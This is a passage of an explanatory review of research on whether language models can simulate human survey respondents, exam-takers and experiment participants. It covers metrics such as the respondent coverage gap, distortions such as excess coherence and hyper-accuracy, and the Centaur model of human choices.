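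This design allows a comparison with simple statistical baselines. One baseline predicts the national result for every group. A stronger one adds the group's typical difference from the national result on earlier questions of the same format. On 278 questions the model had not seen, its average total variation distance was 0.0449, against 0.0509 for the stronger baseline and 0.0556 for the national baseline.

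These distances are much smaller than those of Jang and colleagues mainly because Imam supplied the national result, which was already close. The 12% relative gain over the stronger baseline amounts to moving about six answers in every thousand. The polls also contain sampling error. In a poll of 400 people from a group that divides evenly among five options, chance alone would put a distance of about 0.04 between the poll and the group's true opinions. If many of the groups polled were around that size, much of the remaining error is noise that no model could remove, and the model's real advantage is larger than 12%.

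Nearly all of the 278 questions came from survey series that were in the training data. On 1,000 group results for questions with entirely new wording, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did better than Imam's model, with a distance of 0.0331 against 0.0468. Imam also tested his model on surveys conducted after the release of the model he started from, so that model could not have read the results. His model had a distance of 0.0458, against 0.0496 for the stronger baseline. But most of those questions repeated earlier ones, and carrying over each group's last known gap from the national result gave a smaller distance, 0.0405. Imam founded the company that sells the system and has not released the model or its training data, so nobody else can reproduce the results exactly.

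### Whose answers are the reference

A single score for a whole population can hide opposite errors in its subgroups. Suppose half of a population is young and half is old, and 70% of the young and 30% of the old support a policy, so overall support is 50%. A simulation in which 90% of the young and 10% of the old support it also gives 50%, with the right overall spread, but it is wrong by 20 points for each group. Bisbee and colleagues found errors of this type in ChatGPT's answers. Its overall averages were good, but its simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did, often by 10 to 20 points.

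Models also match some groups better than others. Lam and colleagues cite a 2026 study of Singapore by Tan and others, in which simulations were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44. A good score for the whole country could come mostly from its Chinese majority. The wording of a persona can add to the problem. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) includes a prompt for the perspective of "a typical Singaporean" from a given subgroup. Because the prompt is for a typical member, researchers should not expect the replies to show how much the subgroup varies.

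Differences between countries are a harder test. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, used two small models to simulate answers to 42 questions from the European Social Survey in 30 countries. When the persona included only gender, age and birth year, the simulated country averages had no relation to the real ones (a median correlation of −0.03). Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52, and adding further personal details did not consistently improve it. A much higher correlation was possible, since the country averages from two random halves of the real sample had a correlation of 0.98. Averaging the real results of neighbouring countries came closer to each country's actual level than any version of the simulation.

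Even the 0.52 may not measure knowledge of what each country's people think. Wang points out that a country's name could lead a model either to its people's opinions or to what others say about them, and that agreement with national averages doesn't show which. People's ideas about national character tend to agree with one another but not with the nations' measured personalities, so a simulation of Poles might match what foreigners believe about Poles fairly well.

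The sensible reference is the population the researcher wants to draw conclusions about, chosen before looking at the simulated answers. Otherwise it is easy to try several populations and report the one that fits. Wang cites a study by Tao and others that compared five GPT models with values data from 107 countries and territories. The models' default answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, so a test against Americans may be close to a best case. Bisbee and colleagues made the same point about their own test, in which the spread of ChatGPT's answers was still too narrow.

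## Simulated survey samples: whole respondents

A simulated sample can have the right spread of answers to every question and still contain nobody who resembles a real person. Suppose 100 employees say whether they like their job and whether they are looking for another one. Fifty like their job and aren't looking, and the other fifty dislike it and are looking. The table compares them with two simulated samples.

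| Likes the job | Looking for another | Real people | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| No | No | 0 | 25 | 50 |

In both simulated samples, 50 people answer yes to each question, as in the real one, so the total variation distance is 0 and the ratio of standard deviations is 1. But half the people in sample A and everyone in sample B have a combination of answers that no real employee gave. A researcher using sample A would conclude that unhappy employees are no more likely than happy ones to look for another job. Sample B would suggest that only happy employees do.

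Researchers commonly send the model each question separately, which tends to produce something like sample A. Simulated respondents with the same persona then differ only by chance, and the chance variation in one answer is unrelated to the variation in the next. Any link between the answers has to come from the persona.

### The nearest simulated person

It is easy to list the combinations of answers to two questions, but hardly any two real people answer 100 questions identically, so even a perfect simulation would contain few exact matches. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko instead treat each person's 100 answers as a point and measure how close the points are. On a numerical scale, the distance between two answers is the gap divided by the largest possible gap, so answers of 3 and 6 on a scale from 1 to 10 are 3/9, or 0.33, apart. When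 the options have no natural order, the distance is 0 for the same answer and 1 for different answers. The distance between two people is the average over the questions both answered.

For each real person, Kumagae and Kaneko find the nearest simulated person and note the distance. They then take the 95th percentile of these distances, because the maximum could depend on a single eccentric respondent. Finally, they divide by the same quantity calculated among real people only. The result is the respondent coverage gap (RCG):

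RCG = (95th percentile of distances from each real person to the nearest simulated person) / (95th percentile of distances from each real person to the nearest other real person)

If the two percentiles are 0.24 and 0.20, the RCG is 0.24 / 0.20 = 1.2. Dividing matters because the distances depend on the number of questions and people. When Kumagae and Kaneko replaced the simulated people with a separate sample of 100 real people, the average RCG was 1.00, as it should be.

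The off-support ratio (OSR) has the same denominator but looks in the other direction, from each simulated person to the nearest real one:

OSR = (95th percentile of distances from each simulated person to the nearest real person) / (the same denominator)

Together, the ratios distinguish two failures. In contraction, simulated people cluster around typical respondents. They all have a real person nearby, so the OSR is below 1, but real people with unusual views have no simulated person nearby, so the RCG is above 1. In drift, simulated people combine answers in ways that real people don't, and both ratios exceed 1. In an artificial example with 50 real and 50 simulated points, contraction and drift gave similar RCGs (2.06 and 2.17) but OSRs of 0.55 and 2.24.

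### Six models on two American surveys

Kumagae and Kaneko took 100 questions from the American part of the World Values Survey (WVS) and 100 from the 2024 ANES. They formed hundreds of groups of people who share up to eight characteristics, such as women in their thirties, and had six models simulate 100 people from each group. The models answered one question at a time, and the prompt included up to three of the simulated person's earlier answers.

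They also built three statistical baselines. The first draws each answer independently from the frequencies among real people in the group, as in sample A. The second, the Gaussian copula, uses these frequencies and the strength of the link between each pair of questions. The third treats the group as a mixture of two types of people.

| Source of the simulated people | RCG, WVS | RCG, ANES | OSR, WVS | OSR, ANES |
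|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mixture of two types | 1.11 | 1.14 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Independent draws | 1.16 | 1.25 | 0.99 | 1.08 |
| gemma-4-12B | 1.20 | 1.33 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 1.22 | 1.35 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.27 | 1.35 | 1.01 | 1.14 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.27 | 1.35 | 0.99 | 1.21 |
| gpt-5.4-nano | 1.27 | 1.37 | 0.99 | 1.17 |
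| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.28 | 1.28 | 0.72 | 0.85 |

All six models left a larger gap than drawing each answer independently, which ignores every link between questions. Llama, Gemma and Gemini produced respondents clustered too closely around typical people on both surveys. The other three models drifted on the ANES.

The baselines had a large advantage because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same people they were judged on. When they instead fitted the baselines to 100 other people from the same group, the copula's RCG on the WVS rose from 1.05 to 1.09, and that of independent draws rose by only 0.01. The models still did worse than every baseline, except that Llama tied with independent draws on the ANES. But even these baselines used 100 real people's answers to the whole questionnaire, and the models had none. The comparison therefore shows how close a simulation could come to real people,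 but not that a copula could replace a model in a survey nobody has run yet.

Part of the models' gap comes from errors on single questions. Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the simulated answers until each question had the human distribution, which removed roughly a third to a half of the excess over 1. After this adjustment, the models did better than independent draws but still worse than the copula, so the rest of the gap must come from how answers combine.

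Other changes had limited benefits. Raising the temperature hardly changed the RCG, though it moved some models from contraction towards drift. Giving each simulated person their full history of answers reduced the RCG for every model, but never to the copula's level. Two stronger models, gpt-5.4 and gemini-3.1-pro-preview, did about as well as independent draws on the ANES, but they contracted more. On the WVS, gpt-5.4 had an OSR of 0.69, compared with 0.99 for the smaller version. Simulating 10,000 people per group instead of 100 lowered the RCG of three models to between 1.09 and 1.13 on the WVS, whereas independent draws reached 1.00.

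The OSR is a rather lenient test of drift. Independent draws score 0.99 on the WVS, even though they don't reproduce how real people's answers combine, because the denominator depends on the most isolated real people, who are far from everyone. When the OSR uses the median instead of the 95th percentile, independent draws score 1.19, and the three models that had looked on target score about 1.18. The typical person these models simulate is therefore clearly farther from real people than a typical real person is.

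Contraction can remove a kind of person altogether. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, gave models up to 500 personas with four details each and asked "tick all that apply" questions. In the American sample, 22.1% of real respondents had visited an emergency room, but with two of the five models no simulated respondent had. Across three questions from two surveys, there were 128 pairs of model and answer option, and in 66 of them no simulated respondent chose the option. When Doudkin asked for population percentages directly, without personas, the average error fell from 12.4 points to 6.3, much as in Jang and colleagues' experiment. Since a model can match single questions well without simulating any respondents, a good match isn't evidence that it simulates them.

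A check on correlations can also miss the problem. One published score averages each demographic group's answers to each question and tests whether the averages for different questions rise and fall together across groups. Independent draws score 0.994 out of 1 on the WVS, as high as one half of the real sample scores against the other half. The score can't detect the fault because shuffling each question's answers among the members of a group doesn't change the group's averages.

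### The Lithuanian audit

Psychologists have long had tests for whether the answers to a questionnaire fit together. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, applied several of them to 37 models. Their human data came from 263 Lithuanian employees who answered 68 questions in the spring of 2020 about change at work, their engagement and their own performance. Lithuanian is useful here because models are trained on relatively little Lithuanian text. In a test of whether models could reproduce the questions from memory, none got more than 4.7% nearly right.

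Each model answered as 100 of these employees. Each persona contained 11 details, including age, education, job level, sector and how relevant the person found recent changes at work. The simulated answers were scored from 0 to 1, where 1 means they match the human sample perfectly. The score combines five comparisons: the spread of answers, the correlations between questions, the internal consistency of one questionnaire, the strength of one indirect effect, and the differences between groups such as managers and other staff.

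| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Gaussian copula fitted to all 263 people | 0.94 |
| Real answers of the 100 people | 0.89 |
| Real answers of a random fifth of the sample (53 people) | 0.83 |
| Gaussian copula fitted to the other 163 people | 0.82 |
| Best model, MiniMax-M3 | 0.81 |
| Median model | 0.71 |
| Worst model | 0.59 |
| Independent draws | 0.44 |

The copula in the top row scores better than real people because it was fitted to the same data it is scored against. The copula fitted to the other 163 people is a fairer comparison, and the best model only matches it. That tie depends on how the five comparisons are weighted. If the indirect effect and the group differences count for more, the best model scores better, 0.80 to 0.70.

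The best model's score was also partly luck. The model reproduced the indirect effect almost exactly and scored 1.00 on that comparison, while the 100 people's real answers scored only 0.71. The indirect effects varied widely across the 37 models, so one was fairly likely to land near the right value. However, the ceiling of 0.89 may be slightly too high, because those 100 people belong to the sample that sets the standard.

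The overall score therefore can't establish how far the best model is from real people. For a clearer test, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė trained classifiers to tell simulated questionnaires from real ones. Given one of each, the classifiers picked out the simulated one about 99% of the time for the median model and 97% for the hardest one to detect. They did no better than chance on questionnaires generated by the copula. One likely giveaway is that people chose an end of the scale for 27% of their answers, while six models that the researchers examined more closely did so for only 4%. Telling the models to use the full scale, including the extremes, raised this to 10%.

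The models did get some group differences right. When the researchers switched a persona between manager and non-manager, the answers moved by 0.49 human standard deviations on average, close to the real difference of 0.46, and almost always in the right direction. Changing the persona's gender moved them by only 0.06, and the real men and women didn't differ significantly.

### Answers that fit together too well

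A questionnaire usually measures a trait with several questions, because one answer contains a lot of random error. If the questions measure the same thing, their answers should rise and fall together. The usual measure of this is Cronbach's alpha. For k questions with equal variances and an average correlation of r between them,

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With five questions, an average correlation of 0.38 gives an alpha of 0.75, and a correlation of 0.57 gives 0.87. Psychologists normally welcome a high alpha because it suggests that random error is small.

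Models usually produce higher alphas than people do. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, gave models 816 Chinese participants' answers to a 20-question personality test and had them predict each person's answers to nine other questionnaires, on subjects such as stress and resilience. The average alpha was 0.87 for the models and 0.75 for the participants. In the Lithuanian audit, the models' alpha was higher than the human value in 79% of comparisons, though typically by only 0.05.

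Simulated answers that are more consistent than people's can mislead a researcher who uses a model to try out a new questionnaire. Suppose a ten-question scale has an alpha of 0.87 in simulated answers and 0.75 in people. Cutting it to five questions lowers the simulated alpha to 0.77, so the shorter version looks fine. In people it falls to 0.60, which many psychologists would consider too low.

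Parts of a questionnaire that should measure different traits can also become hard to tell apart in models' answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė checked whether questions from two different parts correlated nearly as strongly as questions from the same part. By the usual cut-off, 67% of the pairs of parts were too similar in the models' answers, compared with 33% in the human data. A researcher relying on the models' answers could wrongly conclude that two traits are one.

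The models' correlations between traits are also too strong. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 2.5 reproduced the pattern of correlations very well, but its correlations were about 1.42 times as far from zero as the human ones. A true correlation of 0.30 would appear as about 0.43. A study needs about 40 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.43, but about 85 people for a correlation of 0.30. A researcher who used the simulated data to choose a sample size would therefore recruit about 40 people and miss the real correlation about half the time.

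Liu and colleagues see this amplification as a strength. Random error weakens the correlations in human data, and they suggest that models filter out this error and reveal the true, stronger correlations. In support, they found stronger correlations among 309 participants who hadn't rushed their answers, and adding random noise to a model's answers reduced the amplification from 1.55 to 1.12.

Noise filtering could explain some of the amplification but probably not all of it. The careful participants' correlations were 1.08 times those of the full sample, far short of 1.42. The experiment that added noise can't identify the cause, because noise weakens any correlation, whatever made it strong. The alphas allow a rough estimate. Under the standard theory of measurement error, if both traits have an alpha of 0.75, removing all the error would multiply their correlation by 1/0.75, or 1.33. The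 models' answers still contain some error, and at their alpha of 0.87 the expected figure is 0.87/0.75, or 1.16. Alpha misses some kinds of error, such as the effect of a bad mood on the day, so noise filtering could explain more than this estimate suggests.

Another likely cause is that the models derived all nine questionnaires from the same 20 answers. Real people's stress also depends on things their personality doesn't determine, such as a sick child, which weakens the correlations between traits. This can't be the only cause either, because a simple method that predicted each person's answers from similar participants amplified the correlations less. Anyone trying to predict the results of a survey of real people needs answers that still contain the error.

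One question from the Lithuanian audit shows how such coherence can arise. Models responded to the statement "I don't like changes" as each of 30 employees, 20 times per employee. Their answers depended heavily on how relevant the employee had rated the changes at work. The correlation between this rating and dislike of change averaged −0.72 across models, against −0.14 among the real employees, so the models were treating a weak tendency almost as a rule. For example, a 29-year-old woman had rated the changes 9 out of 10 for relevance, but her dislike of change, 4 out of 5, was the strongest in the panel. Gemini 3 Flash gave her a 2 in 19 of its 20 attempts.

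### Effects that the people did not show

Excess coherence does more harm when a researcher looks for causes. The Lithuanian survey tested whether people with a better attitude to change perform better because they are more engaged at work. The standard method multiplies the link from attitudes to engagement (0.42) by the link from engagement to performance with attitudes held constant (0.39), which gives an indirect effect of 0.16 for the human respondents. Of the 37 models, 36 also showed a positive indirect effect, but the median was 0.42, and five models had effects between 0.69 and 1.19.

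Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė then examined seven pathways on which the real employees showed no significant indirect effect. The 3,673 simulated questionnaires from all the models combined showed significant effects on four of the seven. One of the seven pathways ran from beliefs about change, through feelings about change, to how well people do their main tasks. Its indirect effect was 0.05 among the employees and 0.23 in the simulated questionnaires.

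That sample is 14 times as large as the human one, and small effects become significant more easily in large samples, so the researchers counted only effects larger than 0.10. Combining the models creates another problem, because if one model tends to give higher answers than another on every question, their combined questionnaires show correlations that neither model shows alone. This may be why only 4 of the 37 models showed the pathway from beliefs to task performance on their own.

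The result per model is a better guide for a researcher who uses only one. Models produced a median of 2 false pathways out of 7, with a range from 0 to 6. At the usual 5% error rate, chance alone would produce fewer than one on average. Some of the seven may be real effects that 263 people were too few to confirm, since one had an indirect effect of 0.09 in the human data. Even so, simulated data seem poorly suited to finding new causal pathways.

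The same distortion affects predictions. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted a formula that predicts performance from attitudes and engagement, then tested it on employees whose data they had set aside. When they fitted it to other real employees, it explained 28% of the variation in performance. When they fitted it to simulated answers, it did worse for 20 of the 37 models than assuming everyone performed at the average level. Four models matched the human result, but the overall score was a poor guide to which ones. MiniMax-M3, which had the best overall score, was among the 20 that did worse than the average.

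### Training a model on human answers

A model can learn how a person's answers go together if its training includes real respondents. Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Beyond Persona Prompting*, used 15,775 people's answers to a 50-question personality test. They summarised each person by five trait scores and trained a small add-on to a language model to turn these scores into answers. To simulate a person, they drew five scores, correlated as they are in real people, and then drew each answer at random from the model's probabilities instead of taking the most likely one. Drawing answers at random restores the variation that the traits don't explain.

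Milano and Marocco tested the method on 20 questions whose answers they had left out of the training. Factor analysis, which finds groups of questions whose answers vary together, gave similar groups for simulated and real people. The similarity was about 0.85 on a scale where 1 is identical, roughly twice what ordinary persona prompts achieved. Such scores need to be compared with the score expected by chance. In the Lithuanian audit, the models averaged 0.86 on the engagement questionnaire, but randomly reassigning the questions still gave 0.76. The chance level in Milano and Marocco's test must be much lower, because the persona prompts scored only about half as much as the trained model.

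Some of the agreement is built in, because Milano and Marocco supplied the correlations between traits. Stronger evidence comes from four questionnaires that were not used in training, on grit, self-esteem, leadership and procrastination. When the simulated people answered them, the personality trait most strongly linked to each score was the one earlier research on people had found, and the link had the right sign. But the method starts from thousands of real people's answers. It may help a researcher try out new questions on a population that has already completed a long questionnaire, but a population that nobody has surveyed provides no data to train on.

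## Psychology experiments and exams: whether models err as people do

Exam answers, unlike opinions about change at work, can be wrong, and psychologists run many experiments to study mistakes. A model that stands in for the participants must therefore make mistakes about as often as they do, and preferably on the same questions or tasks.

### Turing Experiments

Turing's game requires a machine to imitate one person, who may be as unusual as the 13-year-old boy imitated by the chatbot Eugene Goostman. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) proposed the Turing Experiment in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*. In this test, a program simulates every participant in a study, and the researcher checks whether the simulated results match the human ones.

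The program writes a record of the experiment up to the point where the participant responds, and the model completes it. In one record, for example, Ms. Olson has to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and the text stops just before her judgement. In each of the first three experiments, Aher and colleagues created up to 1,000 participants by combining the titles Mr. and Ms. with up to 500 surnames, an equal number from each of five American racial groups. They revised their prompts only until nearly every completion was a usable answer, and looked at the results afterwards, so that they couldn't tune the wording towards the result they wanted.

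Their first experiment was the ultimatum game, in which one player offers another a share of 10 dollars. If the second player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Real people often refuse low offers, though somebody who cared only about money would accept anything above zero. The largest of the five OpenAI models, a version of GPT-3, reproduced this behavior. Its simulated players almost always accepted 5 dollars or more and rarely accepted 1 dollar or less. The smaller models largely ignored the size of the offer. The largest model also produced a difference between the sexes that looks exaggerated. Simulated men accepted 2 dollars from a woman 60% of the time, while simulated women accepted 2 dollars from a man 20% of the time, and the two groups barely overlapped. Studies of real players have also found differences between the sexes, but not consistently.

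The second experiment used garden path sentences, such as "While the student read the notes blew off the desk", which lead readers to misinterpret them. A comma after "read" removes the difficulty. For all 24 sentences tested, simulated readers were more likely to call the sentence ungrammatical without the comma. The match with people is looser than it appears, because the human studies measured how often readers misunderstood such sentences, not whether they called them ungrammatical.

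The third was Stanley Milgram's 1963 study of obedience. An experimenter tells the participant to give a "learner" stronger and stronger electric shocks, up to 450 volts. The learner is an actor, and the shocks are fake. In Milgram's study, 26 of 40 people (65%) continued to the end, compared with 75 of 100 simulated participants. With samples this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. Of the 25 simulated participants who stopped early, 23 did so after the learner started pounding on the wall. One ended the session by pressing a red stop button that is not in the description of the equipment.

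Descriptions of Milgram's study were almost certainly in the model's training text, so Aher and colleagues also wrote a new scenario, in which participants submerge a drowsy driver in water to keep him awake. Again, 75 of 100 obeyed. The new story follows the same steps as the old one, including a victim who eventually falls silent, so the model may still have drawn on accounts of the original.

### A crowd without errors

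The models failed to reproduce the human result in the fourth experiment, and the better models did worse. The experiment tested the wisdom of crowds, the finding that a group's middle estimate, or median, is often closer to the truth than most of its members' estimates. Francis Galton, an early statistician, recorded 787 guesses at the weight of an ox. The median was off by 9 pounds, less than 1%, although the middle half of the guesses spanned 74 pounds.

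Aher and colleagues added the title Mx. and simulated 1,500 people answering general-knowledge questions, five of which came from an earlier study with 52 participants. The prompt stated that participants could not look anything up and should guess if unsure. The table gives the median answer and, in brackets, the width of the range containing the middle half of the answers.

| Question | Truth | People | Original GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
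|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bones in an adult's body | 206 | 190 (108) | 136 (346) | 206 (0) |
| Melting point of aluminium, °C | 660 | 240 (532) | 435 (887) | 660 (0) |
| 100 °C in degrees Fahrenheit | 212 | 200 (195) | 100 (132) | 212 (0) |
| Length of a year on Mars, in Earth days | 687 | 365 (376) | 327 (658) | 687 (0) |
| Speed of sound in air, metres per second | 343 | 333 (884) | 348 (365) | 340 (0) |

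A range of 0 means that at least half of GPT-4's simulated participants gave exactly the same answer. Aher and colleagues call this the hyper-accuracy distortion.

Such a crowd can't show the wisdom of crowds, because the effect depends on errors that cancel out. Suppose three people guess that the body has 150, 200 and 280 bones. They are wrong by 56, 6 and 74, but their average, 210, is wrong by only 4. For any set of guesses,

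(average guess − truth)² = average of (guess − truth)² − average of (guess − average guess)²

The first term on the right measures how wrong the individuals are, and the second measures how much they disagree. For a given amount of individual error, the more they disagree, the more accurate their average is. If everyone answers 206, both terms are zero and the crowd has no advantage over its members. A researcher who ran only the simulation would conclude that pooling guesses doesn't help.

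The simulation would also miss the cases in which crowds fail. Real people's median answer for Mars was 365, the length of Earth's year in days, so many probably made the same mistake, which averaging can't remove. One intermediate version of GPT-3 also had a median of 365, with a range of 254, quite close to the human result. GPT-4 no longer showed this resemblance.

Aher and colleagues suspected that the training that teaches models to be helpful and truthful caused the distortion. It grew with successive versions of GPT-3, which presumably had more of this training, but OpenAI had not published enough detail to confirm that. Later research is consistent with their suspicion. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), Binz, Akata and colleagues find that the training after the text-prediction stage makes models' behaviour less like people's, across model families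 and sizes.

The same distortion affects fiction. Aher and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a story about a five-year-old called Alice who wonders how long a trip to the moon would take. In the story, Alice divides 238,900 miles by 60 miles an hour, gets 3,982 hours and correctly converts this to 166 days.

### Simulated exam-takers

Exam boards face Alice's problem on a large scale. Before using a new question, they try it out on students to find out how hard it is. This is slow and expensive, so simulated students would save a lot of money. But *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which the simulated students were far too good. In one, strong models scored between the 95th and 99th percentiles of American pupils on national mathematics and reading tests. In another, OpenAI's o1 got 99.0% of answers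 right whichever persona it had. A third tested whether answers become more accurate as the prompt describes a more able student. On school science questions, GPT-4 scored 0.74 on this measure, worse than the weaker GPT-3.5 at 0.86.

These scores are useless for measuring difficulty. The simplest standard formula gives the probability that a student of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly as

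1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

If nearly every simulated student answers every question correctly, all the questions look extremely easy and there is little information for ranking them.

Zhou and colleagues tried to fix this with a well-known set of answers from 536 middle-school students to 15 questions on subtracting fractions. Education researchers had already worked out that the questions require five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number. A student can have or lack each skill, which makes 32 possible profiles. Zhou and colleagues told the model in words what a student with a given profile could and couldn't do, then had it take the test as that student. Of the eight model set-ups they tested, the table shows the one that improved most, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash with reasoning switched on.

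| Simulated students | Rank correlation with the real difficulties | Typical error in difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No profile | 0.24 | 6.31 |
| Each skill present or absent at random | 0.86 | 1.30 |
| Profiles as common as among the real students | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The errors are in the units of b. If a student has an even chance of answering a question correctly, an estimate of b that is 0.9 too low implies a 71% chance, and one that is 6.31 too low implies 99.8%. The repair therefore makes a useless estimate usable, though still rough.

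The last row uses information an exam board wouldn't have for a new population, because Zhou and colleagues estimated how common each profile was from the same 536 students' answers. The random profiles did nearly as well without it. But a list of missing skills largely determines which questions a student should get wrong, so most of the realism probably came from the researchers' analysis of fractions, not from anything the model had learned about how children make mistakes. The evaluation also used only whether answers were right or wrong, so it can't show whether simulated students gave the same wrong answers as real ones, which a teacher who wants to practise spotting misconceptions would need to know.

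### The missing bottom of the scale

Questionnaires about people's abilities have a similar problem. Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, used a South Korean survey in which 6,245 adults rated how well they could do 14 tasks on a computer or mobile device, from 1 ("not at all") to 4 ("very much"). They had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answer as 1,300 personas whose mix of age, education, region and sex matched the population's.

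| | Computer: people | Computer: model | Mobile: people | Mobile: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers of "not at all" | 21.5% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 0.3% |
| Respondents who chose it for all seven tasks | 14.2% | 0% | 6.5% | 0% |

The gap was greatest among the people a survey of digital skills most needs to reach. Among real respondents aged 60 or over with at most primary education, 86.3% answered "not at all" to all seven computer tasks, while none of the matching personas did.

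A test developer who trusted the simulated answers would make two bad decisions. Since almost no simulated respondents chose the lowest option, the developer would merge it with the next one, which would give 25.8% of real respondents the same lowest possible computer score and make them impossible to tell apart. The developer would also add harder computer tasks, although the real population needed easier ones too. The usual reliability check would not reveal the problem, because Cronbach's alpha for the simulated answers was about 0.94.

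Song and Hong preregistered three fixes. They removed an instruction not to stereotype, reversed the order of the options, and gave each persona details of a matching real respondent's access to and use of digital technology. None restored the low scores. The third resembles the fix that worked for fractions, and it probably failed because the model had to infer the weakness from related facts, whereas Zhou and colleagues stated the weakness itself. But a researcher who already knows what each person cannot do has less need for the test.

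### Centaur and the next choice

Another approach is to train a model on what people did, including their mistakes. In *Centaur* (2024), Binz, Akata and colleagues presented such a model, and *Nature* published a revised account, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They started from Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and trained a small add-on, 0.15% of its size, on Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments on gambling, memory, learning and planning. They wrote out each person's whole session as text but corrected the model only on the participant's responses, so it learned to predict what people do, not how experimenters word instructions.

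Suppose a model is predicting the choices of a participant who repeatedly picks one of two slot machines, A or B. So far she has chosen A, A and B and won 3, 1 and 7 points. From this transcript, the model might give a 70% probability that she chooses B next. Its penalty is −ln 0.7, or 0.36, if she does, and −ln 0.3, or 1.20, if she chooses A. Her real choice and its payoff then go into the transcript, and the model predicts the choice after that. A wrong prediction doesn't affect later ones, because the model always continues from what she really did.

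Binz and colleagues kept 10% of the participants out of the training and calculated the average penalty on their choices. Lower is better.

| Predictor | Average penalty | Equivalent probability given to the real choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Specialised cognitive models | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama without the extra training | 0.58 | 56% |

The cognitive models are formulas that psychologists designed for particular tasks, for instance to describe how quickly people learn from rewards. Centaur did better than these in all but one experiment. Some of its lead may come from how Binz and colleagues fitted the formulas. They used one set of values for all participants, so a formula had the same learning speed for everyone, whereas Centaur could adjust its predictions to a slow learner based on the transcript. Fitting the formulas to each person separately would give them some of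 the same advantage, but would require data from that person.

Centaur also predicted choices in experiments that were not in its training data. On a planning task with magic carpets in place of the familiar spaceships, its penalty was 0.51, compared with 0.63 for Llama and 0.61 for the cognitive model. On a game with three slot machines, where the closest training example had two, the penalty was 0.42 for Centaur, 0.62 for Llama and 0.98 for the cognitive model.

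### Above the noise ceiling

Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with an estimated noise ceiling in two experiments, one where people chose between gambles and one where they chose between a smaller sum now and a larger sum later. Centaur did substantially better than the ceiling in both, which should be impossible because the ceiling is the best score any predictor could reach.

No predictor can beat the true ceiling for the information it has, but the estimate was a ceiling for a different task. It treated each choice as a separate draw, as if a predictor could know only the question. In the earlier example of a 60/40 split, knowing how each person leans raised the best possible score from 60 matches to at least 80. Centaur's transcript included the participant's earlier choices, which contain information about how that person leans.

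Another problem with the second experiment is that it chose each offer based on the participant's previous answer, as Oh and Gobet (2026) point out in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. The choices are therefore linked, so a ceiling that treats them as independent was probably too low from the start.

Binz and colleagues also had Centaur predict each choice without seeing the person's earlier ones. It then did about as well as the specialised cognitive models and captured roughly half of the explainable variation. So in these two experiments, its lead over those models came from using the person's earlier choices. That ability is useful for predicting individuals, but it is weaker evidence that Centaur gives a better general account of how people weigh up gambles.

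### Letting Centaur play by itself

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur as a simulated participant, which must continue from its own earlier choices instead of a real person's. In a slot-machine game, Centaur scored 54.12 points on average and people scored 52.78, with almost identical standard deviations of 2.89 and 2.90. They counted the averages as equivalent because the difference was within 3 points, although that margin is about as large as a standard deviation. In the spaceship task, some people simply repeat a choice that was rewarded, while others take into account where each ship usually goes. Centaur's simulated players showed the same mixture. In economic games, people predict other people's play better than an artificial player's, and so did Centaur, which was right 64% of the time about humans and 35% of the time about the artificial player.

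*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion after comparing Centaur's predictions with the behaviour it generates. Centaur failed most clearly on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in its training data. Participants sort cards by a rule they have to discover, such as colour, and the rule changes without warning. People often keep using the old rule for a while, or abandon a rule that still works. Centaur made both mistakes substantially more often than people did. A specialised model was better than Centaur at both predicting people's choices and generating similar ones.

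Even when a model's generated behaviour closely matches people's, the match does not show what produced that behaviour. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur reproduces the mixture of strategies people use in the spaceship task, but argues that the model has no explicit mechanism for the planning that the task is supposed to reveal.

### Shaming and shaving

The published abstract describes Centaur as able to predict and simulate behaviour "in any experiment expressible in natural language". *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested this with moral judgements. A 2023 study by Dillion and others had found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's and people's ratings of 464 scenarios. Schröder and colleagues took 30 of these scenarios and changed a few words in each so that the meaning changed a lot.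 They asked 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded set, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and had four models rate both.

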